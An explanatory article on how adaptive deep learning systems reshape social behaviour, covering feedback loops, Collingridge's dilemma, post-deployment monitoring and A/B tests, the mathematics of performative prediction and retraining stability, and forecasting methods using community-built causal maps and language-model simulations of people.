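# Predicting and monitoring the social effects of adaptive deep learning systems

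## Why social effects are hard to foresee and hard to undo

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence behind most current chatbots, image recognisers and recommendation feeds. Engineers build these systems by fitting a large mathematical model to examples rather than writing rules by hand, and they often keep fitting the model after release. For example, a video app updates its recommendations from what viewers watched last week, and a chatbot company adjusts its model towards answers that users rated highly. A system is adaptive if its behaviour changes after release because its owner, or an automatic procedure, retrains or updates it on data from its own use.

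A system used by millions of people can alter social structures, which are lasting patterns in how people deal with one another, such as markets, professions or the flow of political news. Designers often fail to foresee these effects, and by the time the effects are visible, people have usually arranged their work and habits around the system. Researchers and regulators therefore try to forecast effects before release and use post-deployment monitoring to collect data on use and its consequences afterwards.

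### How a deep learning model is trained

A deep learning model is a long chain of simple arithmetic. It first turns its input, such as a sentence, a photograph or a list of videos someone has watched, into numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, called parameters, adds up the results and passes them through a simple function to the next layer. Large models have billions of parameters. Before training, the parameters are random and the output is useless.

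Training sets a model's parameters. For example, a model might be trained to predict whether a viewer will finish a video. The training program feeds in a past case and the model puts the probability at 0.3, but the record shows that the viewer did finish. A formula turns the gap into an error score. The program then uses calculus to find which tiny change to each parameter would reduce the error, and adjusts the parameters accordingly. After many millions of these steps, engineers test the model on cases left out of the training and count how often it is right. Veale, in *Shadow of the smart machine*, calls this a good snapshot of performance, but says its drawback is that a model in use changes the environment its next inputs come from.

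No one writes down a deep learning model's reasons for ranking one video above another. An engineer can print out every parameter and still not learn them, because they are spread across a huge number of small products and sums, few of which correspond to anything a person would recognise. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes the inner workings of current models as "poorly understood". Such a model is called a black box because people can observe its outputs but cannot work out the reasons for them by inspecting its parts. The term also covers models that their owners keep secret, even if those models are quite simple.

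Veale suspects that the unknowable part is often smaller than people imagine, but even a fully readable model can have effects that its designers did not intend. *AI Systems and Continuous Social Impact*, by LaRosa and Douglas, describes a risk model, much simpler than a neural network, that Allegheny County in Pennsylvania introduced in 2016 to help caseworkers assess reports of child abuse. The county had too few records of actual abuse to train on, so the designers used two stand-ins, whether someone reported the same child again within two years and whether the child entered foster care within two years. Reports of neglect often reflect poverty. The tool therefore came to predict which families people would report, and the extra scrutiny of flagged families could generate more reports. The paper gives no figures and relies on an account by the writer Virginia Eubanks, so the size of the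 harm is uncertain. But the mechanism is visible in the choice of stand-ins, and inspecting the model's inner workings would not have revealed anything more about it.

### What "adaptive" can mean

People apply the word "adaptive" to three different arrangements. In the most literal one, the parameters change while the system runs. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical video app that uses reinforcement learning. The app picks a clip, records how long the viewer watches, and updates its rule for picking the next clip without an engineer's involvement. The designers supply a score called a reward signal, such as total watch time, rather than a definition of a good recommendation, and the training procedure looks for whatever raises that score.

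Other companies retrain their models periodically on weeks or months of user behaviour, and the model does not change between updates. The large social media sites mostly worked this way when Gilbert and colleagues wrote. But the new data come from people who were looking at what the old version showed them, so a video it never recommended has hardly any viewers to learn from. This is a feedback loop, in which a system's outputs change the data it later learns from.

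People also adapt to fixed models. Veale points to guides that teach borrowers how to improve their credit scores. A borrower who follows one may get a better score without becoming more likely to repay. A fixed scoring model is not an adaptive system under the definition above, although the model and its borrowers together do change. Someone who reruns last year's tests on the model will therefore get last year's results, even if its effects on borrowers have changed.

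### From one thermostat to a whole town

Gilbert and colleagues also distinguish three kinds of feedback, which they illustrate with a thermostat. An ordinary thermostat uses control feedback. It keeps switching the furnace on or off in response to the temperature it reads, but the rule it follows stays as the engineer set it.

A smart thermostat also tracks how well it has held the room at the target temperature and adjusts how quickly it turns on the furnace. This is behavioural feedback, because experience changes the rule itself. If most households in a town install one, residents get used to finer control, their idea of a comfortable home shifts, and so does the electrical load of buildings and whole districts. The thermostats have no sensors for these changes, but the changes affect the conditions under which they all operate. Gilbert and colleagues call this exo-feedback, short for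 exogenous feedback.

The video app has the same layers. When a viewer skips a cookery clip, the app offers something else (control). Over many viewers, training shifts the app towards the kinds of clip that hold attention longer (behavioural). Then the people who make videos notice what gets views and turn to outrage or conspiracy (exo-feedback). Engineers can test the first step in a laboratory and simulate much of the second. The third depends on people outside the company who have not yet encountered the system, and much of the social effect comes from their reactions. Models that are retrained only occasionally can also produce such reactions, a problem that the theory of performative prediction treats mathematically.

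### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge described a general form of this difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, society can still steer it but does not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. He wrote in the book that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

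The motor car illustrates both difficulties. In 1905 Commercial Motor's *Royal Commission on the Motor Car Acts* gave dust as the main cause of public feeling against cars, and Hansard (1908) records a speaker in the House of Lords calling the dust nuisance "absolutely inherent" to them. Sealed road surfaces later eliminated most of the dust. Suburbs where residents depended on cars took decades to appear, and by then reducing that dependence meant rebuilding cities.

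Collingridge called this later condition entrenchment. One route to it is a feedback loop he called the hedging circle. Energy planners expect demand to grow and fear a shortage more than a surplus, so they build extra capacity. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply and use more. The forecast comes true, and the planners take this as a reason to build more.

Collingridge did not think the problem was hopeless. He advised choosing technologies whose mistakes come to light quickly and cost little to correct, which tends to mean small units, low fixed costs and several options kept open. He called the expense of correcting a mistaken decision its control cost. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers cite the dilemma much more than they engage with these remedies. They also note that Collingridge never explains how to determine who is affected by a technology, or how those people are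 to gain influence over it. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) applies the hopeful side of his argument to AI, and traces the dilemma to human decisions and institutions, which people can change.

A company can replace an adaptive model overnight, which nobody can do with a power station, but it cannot so easily reverse the changes that people and organizations made because of the model. A firm that closed its translation department does not get it back when the translation software reverts to an earlier version, and data gathered while the faulty version was in use may still go into the next round of training. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, cannot even be replaced overnight, because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, developers cannot recall them.

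When a technology is adopted quickly, there is less time to learn about its effects before it becomes entrenched. By the end of 2025, three years after ChatGPT's launch, at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week, according to the same report. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) observes that many risks of generative AI became apparent only after wide deployment. The safety report describes an "evidence dilemma", in which waiting for conclusive data leaves people exposed to harm, while acting early can entrench a rule that does not work. Governments now face this dilemma. When its scientific panel on AI published a first report in July, the United Nations (2026) described governments as making consequential decisions "under great uncertainty".

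### The lack of agreed methods

Better methods for measuring effects would ease the dilemma by providing evidence earlier. In 2016 Crawford and Calo complained in *Nature* that there were "no agreed methods to assess the sustained effects" of AI systems on human populations, although such systems were already in use in hospitals and courtrooms.

Crawford and Calo (2016) described three ways people were dealing with the social effects of AI. Companies released systems and repaired them after complaints, as Google did in 2015 when its image-recognition software labelled an African American couple as gorillas. Designers asked likely users about their values, but usually assumed that the system would go ahead. Commentators debated thought experiments about whom a driverless car should hit, which did not address how such cars would affect congestion or public transport. Crawford and Calo called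 instead for a "social-systems analysis" that would cover all affected parties, run from conception to regulation, and draw on fields such as law, sociology and anthropology. Their article is stronger on which questions to ask than on how to measure the answers. Ten years later, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) still lists inferring real-world effects from tests of a model's capabilities as an open problem.

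### What monitoring records

If tests before release predict so little, the evidence has to come from systems in use. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) sorts this evidence into three kinds. The last column of the table lists the gaps that Ziosi and colleagues found in each.

| Kind of data | What it covers | Usual holder | Gaps in 2026 |
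|---|---|---|---|
| Model integration and usage | Which firms and sectors build a model into their products, and how heavily they use it | Companies that host models | Limited disclosure; reliance on surveys, public registries and voluntary reports |
| Application usage | What people do with a product: activity logs, feedback, types of task | Companies that make the application | Inconsistent practice, few standards, unresolved privacy concerns |
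| Impacts and incidents | Harms, near misses, and changes in such things as employment or income | No single holder: incident databases, survey researchers, statistical offices | Voluntary incident databases that do not work together |

The first two rows are usage data, which show who uses a system, for what and how often. Only the last row covers what happens to people, and even those records do not show whether the system caused it. Suppose that employers in some region adopt software that ranks job applications. Integration data show that 60% of large employers use it, application data show that it ranked two million applications last year, and impact data show 300 complaints and a 10% fall in the hiring of people over 50. Measuring the software's effect on hiring also requires the counterfactual, which is the number of people over 50 the same employers would have hired without it. None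 of the three sets of records contains that number, and a recession could explain the whole fall. *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* (Whittlestone and Clarke, 2022) describes the general problem that the effects of AI are hard to separate from those of other technologies and social changes.

Stein and colleagues recommend linking the three kinds of data with economic statistics and surveys of affected people to infer causes. Linking lets researchers use the application logs to convert 300 complaints into a rate. It could also show that hiring fell only among employers with the software, which would raise the suspicion that the software was responsible. But those employers may already have been cutting staff when they bought it.

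Records can mislead when they don't show what would have happened if people had acted differently. Crawford and Calo recount a 2015 study of a model that predicted which hospital patients would develop complications from pneumonia. It worked well in most situations, but it classed patients with asthma as fit to go home, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The hospital had always sent these patients straight to intensive care, so the training records rarely listed them as needing further care and didn't show how they would have fared without intensive care.

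### A/B tests and their limits

Companies that run online services have a direct way to get at a counterfactual, the A/B test. They give a new version of the system to a random share of users, leave the rest on the old one, and compare behaviour. Because chance alone decides who gets which, the two groups are alike on average in age, mood, politics and everything else, and the users on the old version stand in for what the others would have done. The estimate is a subtraction:

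effect = average outcome with the new version − average outcome with the old version

If people with the new version watch 31 minutes of video a day and the others watch 30, the new version adds about one minute. The margin of error on that estimate halves each time the groups grow fourfold, so a company with millions of users can detect very small effects.

An A/B test, which compares users on a new version of a system with users on the old one, detects effects only on the outcomes the company measures, typically over days or weeks. Clicks and minutes are easy to log, but trust in news and the loss of a skill are harder to record and may take years to change noticeably. The comparison also weakens when the groups influence each other, as when users on the new version send videos to friends on the old one, or when the company retrains both versions on data from both groups.

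Exo-feedback is even harder to detect. While only 1% of viewers have a new recommender, video makers have little reason to change what they produce. Once everyone has it, video makers adapt, and viewers see different videos from those in the test. A company can measure something closer to the full effect by switching some whole cities or countries to the new version but not others, but it then compares a few dozen places instead of millions of people, so the margin of error is larger.

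## The mathematics of predictions that change what they predict

An A/B test on 1% of viewers misses changes that occur only once everyone has the new system. Theorists have tried to model such changes mathematically, starting from performative prediction, a prediction that changes the outcome it predicts because people act on it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021; first presented in 2020) gives the example of a bank that expects a borrower to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Traffic forecasts often have the reverse effect, because drivers who hear that a road is clear fill it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, describes both patterns in hospitals, where a forecast of death can lead doctors to withdraw treatment and a forecast of readmission can prompt the care that prevents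 it.

### Can a published forecast come true?

Social scientists argued about this long before machine learning. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern held that accurate economic forecasting was impossible, because any forecast with enough authority would cause economic activity that changed the outcome. Twenty years later the sociologist Robert Merton wrote about the self-fulfilling prophecy, such as the rumour that ruins a sound bank because its depositors believe it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also called *Performative Prediction*, recount how the economists Herbert Simon, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani answered Morgenstern in 1954. Simon wrote about elections, and Grunberg and Modigliani wrote about prices.

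Suppose that some of a candidate's supporters stay at home when a forecast shows her ahead, so that her share of the vote is 0.66 − 0.2 × the published forecast. If the forecaster publishes 60%, she gets 54%. If he publishes 54%, she gets 55.2%, but if he publishes 55%, she gets 55%.

Simon argued that if the response has no jumps, there is always a forecast that equals the result it produces. On a square graph with the forecast along the bottom and the result up the side, the response is an unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge. It must therefore meet the diagonal, where forecast and result are equal. The proof doesn't help a forecaster who doesn't know the response find that point, and it doesn't show that the result there is a good one.

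### From one forecast to a model

Perdomo and colleagues carried the question over to machine learning, where a model makes a separate prediction for each person and its owner retrains it on the results. The usual theory assumes that all cases come from one fixed source. Perdomo and colleagues replaced that source with a distribution map, which links a model's parameters, θ, to D(θ), the population of cases, each with its features and outcome, that arises if the owner releases that model. For instance, if a lending model favours people with few credit cards, applicants will tend to have fewer credit cards.

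The loss ℓ(z; θ) is the model's error score on a single case z, such as the squared gap between prediction and outcome. A model's performative risk is its average loss on the population that its own release produces. With E for the average:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], where z comes from D(θ)

The θ appears twice because a change to the model alters both the predictions and the cases it has to predict.

Companies mostly cope with shifting data by retraining. In the idealised version, repeated risk minimisation, the owner releases a model, collects unlimited data from the resulting population, fits the model with the lowest average loss on those data, releases that one, and starts again:

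next θ = the θ′ that minimises E[ℓ(z; θ′)], where z comes from D(θ)

A model is performatively stable if this procedure returns the same model. Its predictions are the best available for the population that it has itself produced, so the owner has no reason to change it:

stable θ = the θ′ that minimises E[ℓ(z; θ′)], where z comes from D(stable θ)

A model is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower average loss after its own release:

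optimal θ = the θ that minimises PR(θ)

Data from the current population is enough to check whether a model is stable, but checking whether it is optimal requires comparing the populations that would exist under different models, and only one of those exists at a time.

### A coin whose bias depends on the prediction

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. To give it a setting, suppose that a video app predicts whether viewers will click on a cookery clip. Half the viewers subscribe to a cookery channel (x = +1) and half don't (x = −1). The model predicts a click with probability 1/2 + θx, and the actual probability is

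1/2 + μx + εθx

If predictions had no influence, the click rate would be 1/2 + μ for subscribers and 1/2 − μ for the others. The number ε measures how strongly the prediction influences clicks, here through how prominently the app displays the clip. Let both μ and ε be 0.2. While the app predicts 50% for everyone (θ = 0), 70% of subscribers and 30% of the others click. An engineer who fits a model to those data and ignores the influence of its predictions gets θ = 0.2, a prediction of 70% for subscribers. After the model's release, the app displays the clip more prominently to subscribers, and 74% of them click.

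Retraining on the new data gives θ = 0.24, because the retraining rule in this example comes to

next θ = μ + εθ

Further rounds give 0.248 and 0.2496, converging to μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25. At that point the model predicts a 75% chance that a subscriber will click, and 75% of subscribers do. However, the average squared error is 1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ², which is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.333.

| Model | θ | Prediction for subscribers | Subscribers who click | Average squared error |
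|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its own influence | 0.2 | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 0.333 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.183 |

The optimal model predicts that 83% will click when 77% will, yet it has the lowest error of the three. Squared error is the sum of two terms, the squared gap between the predicted and actual rates and the uncertainty about what any one viewer will do, which is greatest when the odds are even. Compared with the stable model, the optimal model's exaggeration adds 0.0044 to the first term and takes 0.0086 off the second, so it lowers its error by making people more predictable. The two groups' click rates began 40 percentage points apart and are 53 points apart under the optimal model.

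Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning, which means fitting the population as it currently is. On data from the stable model's population, the optimal model has an error of 0.194, worse than the stable model's 0.1875. Its error drops to 0.183 only after its release, so an engineer who retrains on past data will never find it. But a company that tests versions on live users and keeps whichever predicts best will drift towards it, even if nobody there intends to steer. Even a small A/B test would pick up the gain, because in this example each viewer reacts to their own prediction.

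### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and the population is not too sensitive. Smooth means that a small change in the case or the parameters changes the slope of the loss only slightly, by at most β times the size of the change. Strongly convex means that the loss, seen as a function of the parameters, curves upwards like a bowl with a curvature of at least γ, so there is one clear lowest point. Sensitivity, ε, is the most that the data can move for each unit of change in the parameters. The measure of movement is the earth mover's distance, the least work it takes to reshovel one distribution into the shape of another. Under these conditions,

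distance from the stable model after retraining ≤ (εβ/γ) × distance before

If the ratio εβ/γ, which later papers call ρ, is below 1, the gap keeps shrinking. In the cookery example ρ is 0.2, so the gap falls from 0.05 to 0.01 to 0.002. When ρ is close to 1, the gap shrinks very slowly. At 0.95, the owner could need 90 rounds to close 99% of it, or seven and a half years of monthly retraining. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) relates ρ to whether a system that has settled can attach valid margins of error to its predictions.

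Perdomo and colleagues also showed that stable and optimal models lie close together when sensitivity is low and the loss is strongly convex and does not change too steeply from case to case. So if people react only weakly, ordinary retraining does nearly as well as a method that accounts for their reactions.

Retraining can fail if any one of the convergence conditions is missing. Suppose that a traffic model predicts a single number between 0 (clear road) and 1 (jam), and that drivers avoid the road if the number is at least 1/2 and crowd onto it otherwise. A forecast of 0 produces a jam. Retrained on the jam, the model predicts 1, which empties the road, and the cycle repeats forever with every forecast as wrong as possible. No stable forecast exists, because the drivers' response jumps at 1/2. The optimal forecast is 1/2, which has a squared error of 0.25 instead of 1. In another of the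 paper's counterexamples, the loss is linear instead of bowl-shaped, and each retraining moves the model from one end of its range to the other, however weakly the population reacts.

### Neural networks and populations with memory

Deep learning does not satisfy the bowl condition. Two neural networks with different parameters can make identical predictions, for instance if one is a copy of the other with two internal units swapped. The loss, as a function of the parameters, therefore has many equally low points with higher values between them.

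*Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) avoids this problem by measuring how far apart two models are in their predictions instead of their parameters. Squared error is a bowl-shaped function of the prediction, whatever network produced it. This lets the paper prove that retraining converges for neural networks too, although in general only to a small neighbourhood of a stable model. The proof requires a stricter assumption about how people respond: a change of model may make some kinds of case more common and others rarer, but it may not introduce kinds that never occurred before. That assumption fits the paper's own example, in which a social media user edits a rejected post and submits it again. It fits less well when video makers invent a new genre to suit a recommender.

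They used real data in their experiments but simulated people's responses with a resubmission rule they had devised. Perdomo and colleagues had similarly combined real credit records with simulated applicants who adjusted their features by formula. These experiments check the mathematics but provide no evidence of how strongly any actual population reacts.

The original framework also leaves out memory, since D(θ) depends only on the model now in use. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2022), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, let the population's next state also depend on its present one. In one of their examples, retraining works without memory and fails with it. The example can be set at a market, where a forecaster predicts how many thousand people will visit and each forecast repeats the last turnout. If turnout is 1 + 0.6 × the forecast, forecasts that start from 1 run 1.6, 1.96,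 2.18 and level off at 2.5. If visitors also tell their friends, which adds 0.6 × the previous turnout, the forecasts run 2.2, 3.64, 5.37 and never stop growing. Brown and colleagues proved that retraining still converges with memory, but under a tighter limit on sensitivity, which in this example is 0.5 instead of 1.

They also studied groups that react at different speeds. Some loan applicants learn of a bank's new criteria at once, while others are still adapting to criteria the bank has dropped. If the bank waits for the slowest group to catch up before it retrains, it needs about as many rounds to reach a stable state as it would without waiting, but it retrains far less often. An evaluator who measures a new model's effects soon after its release may be measuring mainly its effects on the best-informed people.

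### Accurate forecasts are always possible and sometimes bad

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, answered the part of Morgenstern's question that Simon had left open. Forecasts are calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. Perdomo proved that a forecaster can always achieve calibration efficiently, both overall and within many subgroups at once, even if a small change in the forecast can abruptly change how people respond.

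The forecaster issues predictions round by round, using an algorithm that corrects for its past errors, and saves the version of the model from every round. For each new case, he then picks one of the saved versions at random. This random choice gets around the jumps. The remaining error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of rounds. The proof shows that Morgenstern was wrong about predictions that change outcomes but leave people's recorded features unchanged. It doesn't cover cases where applicants respond by improving their credit files.

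Perdomo then shows that such a success can be worth little. Suppose that an event's real probability is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise. A forecaster who picks at random between 50% and slightly more than 50% is almost perfectly calibrated. The average squared error is about 0.25, the same as when forecasting 50% for a fair coin toss, and no other forecast does worse. If the forecast had been 0%, the event would have happened 1% of the time, and the error would have been 0.01.

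A forecast of 100% would also have had an error of 0.01. If the event is a pupil's graduation, then predicting that everyone will fail and predicting that everyone will pass are equally good by this measure, even though the results for the pupils are very different. Perdomo notes that a designer can choose a loss that rewards the outcome, such as the number of graduates. Someone then has to decide which outcomes are worth steering towards, because a convergence proof doesn't establish that.

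### What retraining converges to when influence is strong

The 2020 theorem applies when people react weakly to predictions. That may be a poor description of a recommendation feed, where position on the screen drives many of the clicks. Several papers from 2026 address stronger reactions.

*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proved that finding a stable model becomes abruptly harder at ρ = 1. Just above that value, finding even an approximately stable model is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, the standard solution of a game between self-interested players. Computer scientists know no efficient method for finding a Nash equilibrium. The result holds even for a simple quadratic loss and a population whose response to the model is linear. It concerns the worst case, so some real problems will be easier, but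 it rules out a retraining schedule that always works.

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoid the obstacle by again letting the owner choose at random among saved models. They prove that this mixture is approximately stable for any distribution map if the training method has low regret, meaning that its average loss over time comes close to that of the best single model in hindsight. In the traffic example, if the forecaster retrains on all past days instead of only the last one, the forecasts run 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and approach 1/2, the optimal value.

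The result matters for any organization that acts on a cutoff. In an example from the paper, schools often give extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a threshold, so a tiny change in the score can determine whether a pupil gets help. The result also extends to populations with memory and to companies whose models act on the same people, such as competing navigation apps. Pricing software that reacts to rivals' prices has the same structure. However, the training methods the paper analyses need a convex loss, which excludes deep networks. A school that adopted the scheme would also have to explain why two pupils with identical records got different scores.

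Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, asks where the process ends up. He splits an outcome such as viewing time into a part that does not depend on the model, the "stable signal", and a part that the model causes:

average outcome = α × stable signal + β × prediction

Here β is the strength of the model's influence, not the smoothness constant above. In his example, 90% of a click comes from display ranking and 10% from the item's quality, yet with retraining the predictions still converge to quality. Suppose clip A would hold viewers for 10 minutes on its merits and clip B for 5, but the first model predicts 2 minutes for A and 8 for B. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.9, each retraining moves each prediction a tenth of the way towards the clip's true value. A's prediction overtakes B's at the eighth retraining, and the predictions converge to 10 and 5.

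If β is 1.5, the predictions grow without limit. Hardt's remedy is to penalise large predictions, a technique called regularisation that engineers normally use for other reasons. A suitably strong penalty makes the two predictions settle at 2 and 1 minutes. These values are wrong, but their order is correct, which may be enough for a company that only needs a ranking.

This result is more reassuring than the rest of the literature, but it depends on assumptions that feeds may not satisfy. The order of the items is preserved if the model influences every item equally strongly. Under Hardt's formula for unequal influence, the order can reverse. If display affects clip A with a strength of 0.5 and clip B with 0.9, the predictions settle at 2 minutes for A and 5 for B, so B ranks higher because it gains more from prominence. A stable signal also need not reflect quality. In the Allegheny County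 child welfare tool, people's readiness to report poor families would count as a stable signal, and retraining would converge on it. When video makers change what they produce in response to the feed, the signal changes too. Hardt allows for that, but then there may be no single point for the predictions to converge to.

He applies the same algebra to language models that train partly on text from earlier models. If 90% of each round's data is synthetic and the rest is fresh human text, the model's distance from the human distribution shrinks by a tenth each round and halves in about seven. If the developer instead keeps all the old data and adds new text in the same proportions, halving the distance eventually takes about a thousand times as many rounds as have already passed. These figures assume unlimited data in every round, so they leave out sampling error, which can make rare kinds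 of text disappear.

### The map that nobody has

None of these results provides the map D(θ). Before release, the owner has data only from a world without the model, or with its predecessor, which gives a single point on the map. Perdomo and colleagues assume from the start that the owner doesn't know the rest. With retraining, the owner learns one more point from each release, and each release affects real people.

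After release, the owner can easily test whether a model is stable by collecting current data, fitting a new model, and seeing whether it beats the old one. But this test doesn't measure how the predictions affect behaviour. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data collected there give no reason to change the model. At the stable point of the cookery example, the app predicts that 75% of subscribers will click, and 75% do. Its records don't show that the figure would be 70% without the predictions.

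Hardt shows that, in his model, two successive retrainings are enough to measure the strength of the influence. In the cookery example, θ went from 0.2 to 0.24 to 0.248. Dividing the second change, 0.008, by the first, 0.04, gives ε, which is 0.2. A company could run this calculation on its own saved models, which outsiders rarely have. The calculation works only if nothing else changed between the rounds. If tastes or seasons also shifted, the ratio mixes their effect with the model's.

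*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test for whether a model's predictions caused a change in the data or the change would have happened anyway. Standard methods for detecting drift can't distinguish the two, and Gower-Winter and colleagues knew of no dataset in which anyone had detected a change caused by a model. Their test divides cases into groups by the value of some feature, assigns predictions to the groups in a fixed pattern without consulting the model, and swaps the pattern at intervals. If cases of some kind become more common whenever they receive a certain prediction, the predictions are responsible. On artificial data, the method detected strong effects reliably but weak ones only after long trials, and it raised false alarms in up to 20% of runs. It also requires the model's owner to give some people predictions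 that have nothing to do with them. A video app could do that to a few thousand viewers for a week, but a bank or a hospital would find it much harder to justify.

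## Forecasting effects before release with causal maps and simulated people

Before a system is in use, its designers have no data on how people react to it, but they can try to predict the reactions. One method is to ask the people who will live with the system how their world works and build a model from their answers. A newer method is to have a language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, play the part of those people and observe how they behave in the simulation.

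### Drawing a map with the people affected

Designers can build a wrong assumption about causes into a system before anyone trains it. *Participatory Problem Formulation for Fairer Machine Learning Through Community Based System Dynamics* (Martin, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2020) discusses software that selected American patients with complex health needs for extra help. Its designers used past spending on a patient's care as a stand-in for need. African American patients had worse access to care and so spent less on it, and the software tended to class them as low-risk however ill they were. As with the Allegheny County tool, someone could have questioned the stand-in before release. Martin and colleagues think that African American participants in the design would probably have caught the mistake, which is plausible but untested.

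They propose community-based system dynamics. The engineer Jay Forrester developed system dynamics in the 1950s and used it to show that puzzling swings in companies' inventories came from managers ignoring the feedback effects of their decisions. When he later modelled cities, critics objected that the model reflected his team's assumptions and neglected those of city residents. Practitioners responded by building models in groups. In the community-based version, the people affected learn the method well enough to draw and criticise models themselves.

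The work starts with a graph over time. *Extending the Machine Learning Abstraction Boundary* (Martin, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2020) describes how participants sketch how a quantity has changed, how they hope it will change and how they fear it will. Even the choice of quantity is contentious, since a lender may want to plot profits while borrowers care about their financial well-being.

The participants then draw a causal loop diagram, in which arrows marked plus or minus run from causes to effects. In a lending system, repayments raise a group's average credit score, a higher score brings more loans, and more loans bring more repayments, so this loop reinforces itself. But more loans also bring more defaults, which lower the score and reduce later lending, so the second loop dampens change. The participants also mark the arrows whose effects take a long time to appear. The diagram includes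 causes for which nobody has data, because leaving a cause out amounts to assuming it has no effect.

### From a map to a model that runs

To run the map on a computer, the group sorts its quantities into stocks, which accumulate like water in a bath, and flows, which fill or drain them. The number of borrowers is a stock:

borrowers next year = borrowers now + new loans − loans paid off − defaults

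If x is the probability that a borrower repays in full and y is the length of the loan in years, the two outflows are

loans paid off per year = borrowers × x / y

defaults per year = borrowers × (1 − x) / y

Suppose a lender serves two groups of 4,000 people. Each group has 1,000 borrowers and takes out 200 new five-year loans a year. In group A, 80% of borrowers repay in full, and in group B, 60% do, so A has 40 defaults a year and B has 80. Suppose also that a year of payments raises a borrower's credit score by 10 points and a default lowers it by 150. Group A then gains 10,000 points and loses 6,000, which raises its average score by 1 point a year. Group B gains 10,000 and loses 12,000, which lowers its average by half a point a year.

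The lender wants more business and could either accept applicants with lower scores, which brings 300 new loans a year per group, or double the length of its loans. The table gives the yearly results once the number of borrowers has settled.

| Policy | Borrowers per group | Defaults, A and B | Group A's average score | Group B's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1,000 | 40 and 80 | +1 | −0.5 |
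| Lower score threshold | 1,500 | 60 and 120 | +1.5 | −0.75 |
| Ten-year loans | 2,000 | 40 and 80 | +3.5 | +2 |

The table holds the number of new loans fixed. A computer can simulate the feedback by repeating the calculation in small time steps and letting each new score affect the next round of lending.

Martin and colleagues ran a fuller version for 20 simulated years. Both groups started with an average score of 550, and in year 10 the lender either halved the score threshold or gave longer terms to borrowers with low scores. The two policies raised profits by almost exactly the same amount, so a lender that looked only at profits would have no reason to prefer either. The lower threshold left group B slightly worse off and widened the gap between the groups. Longer terms raised both groups' scores, with a larger increase for group B.

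These results illustrate the method and are not evidence about lending, because Martin and colleagues chose the starting values themselves and didn't compare the output with a real lender's records. The results also depend on the assumption that a longer loan is no more likely to fail than a shorter one. If borrowers in group B instead had a 60% chance of getting through each five-year period without defaulting, only 36% would pay off a ten-year loan, and the group's gain in the table would shrink from 2 points a year to 0.2. People who have held such loans may know which assumption is closer to the truth, and they can use the diagram to show where they disagree.

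The method takes a lot of time, and Martin and colleagues leave open how a company with customers worldwide could use it. They also warn that a precise map of a marginalised group's weaknesses could help someone exploit that group. The results could feed into the impact assessments that European law requires for some systems, though the map contains only reactions that participants thought of.

### Language models in the role of people

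Agent-based models simulate each person separately, and large-scale patterns emerge from their interactions. Thomas Schelling's segregation model of the early 1970s is the classic example, and economists have tested pricing programs in artificial markets in a similar way. The simulated people, called agents, traditionally followed a few fixed rules, so they couldn't read a political post or react to what it said.

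A language model can at least write what an offended person might write. The researcher gives it a description of someone and instructs it to act as that person. The description may be a line about age, education and politics, or a whole interview. A separate program supplies a situation, such as a feed of ten posts, and prompts the model for what the simulated person, or agent, does. The program records the answer, updates the simulated world and moves on to the next agent. Each agent's memory is a text record of earlier steps that the program adds to the prompt. The language model doesn't change during the run.

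### Does a simulated person resemble the real one?

The best-known test is by Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. They recruited 1,052 American adults, who each spoke with an AI interviewer for about two hours about their lives and views. The participants also answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, played economic games for real money and took part in five psychology experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) reports that, in the 2024 version of the work, agents built from the interviews matched participants' survey answers 85% as well as participants matched their own earlier answers. That paper uses similar agents to simulate Canadians' views of their government's AI strategy.

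Park and colleagues repeated the analysis in late 2026, mostly with Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model.

| Source of the survey answers | Share that match the person's own |
|---|---|
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Agent given demographic details | 60.4% |
| Agent given the interview | 69.4% |
| Agent given the interview and answers to other survey questions | 72.8% |
| The same, using an open-weight model trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
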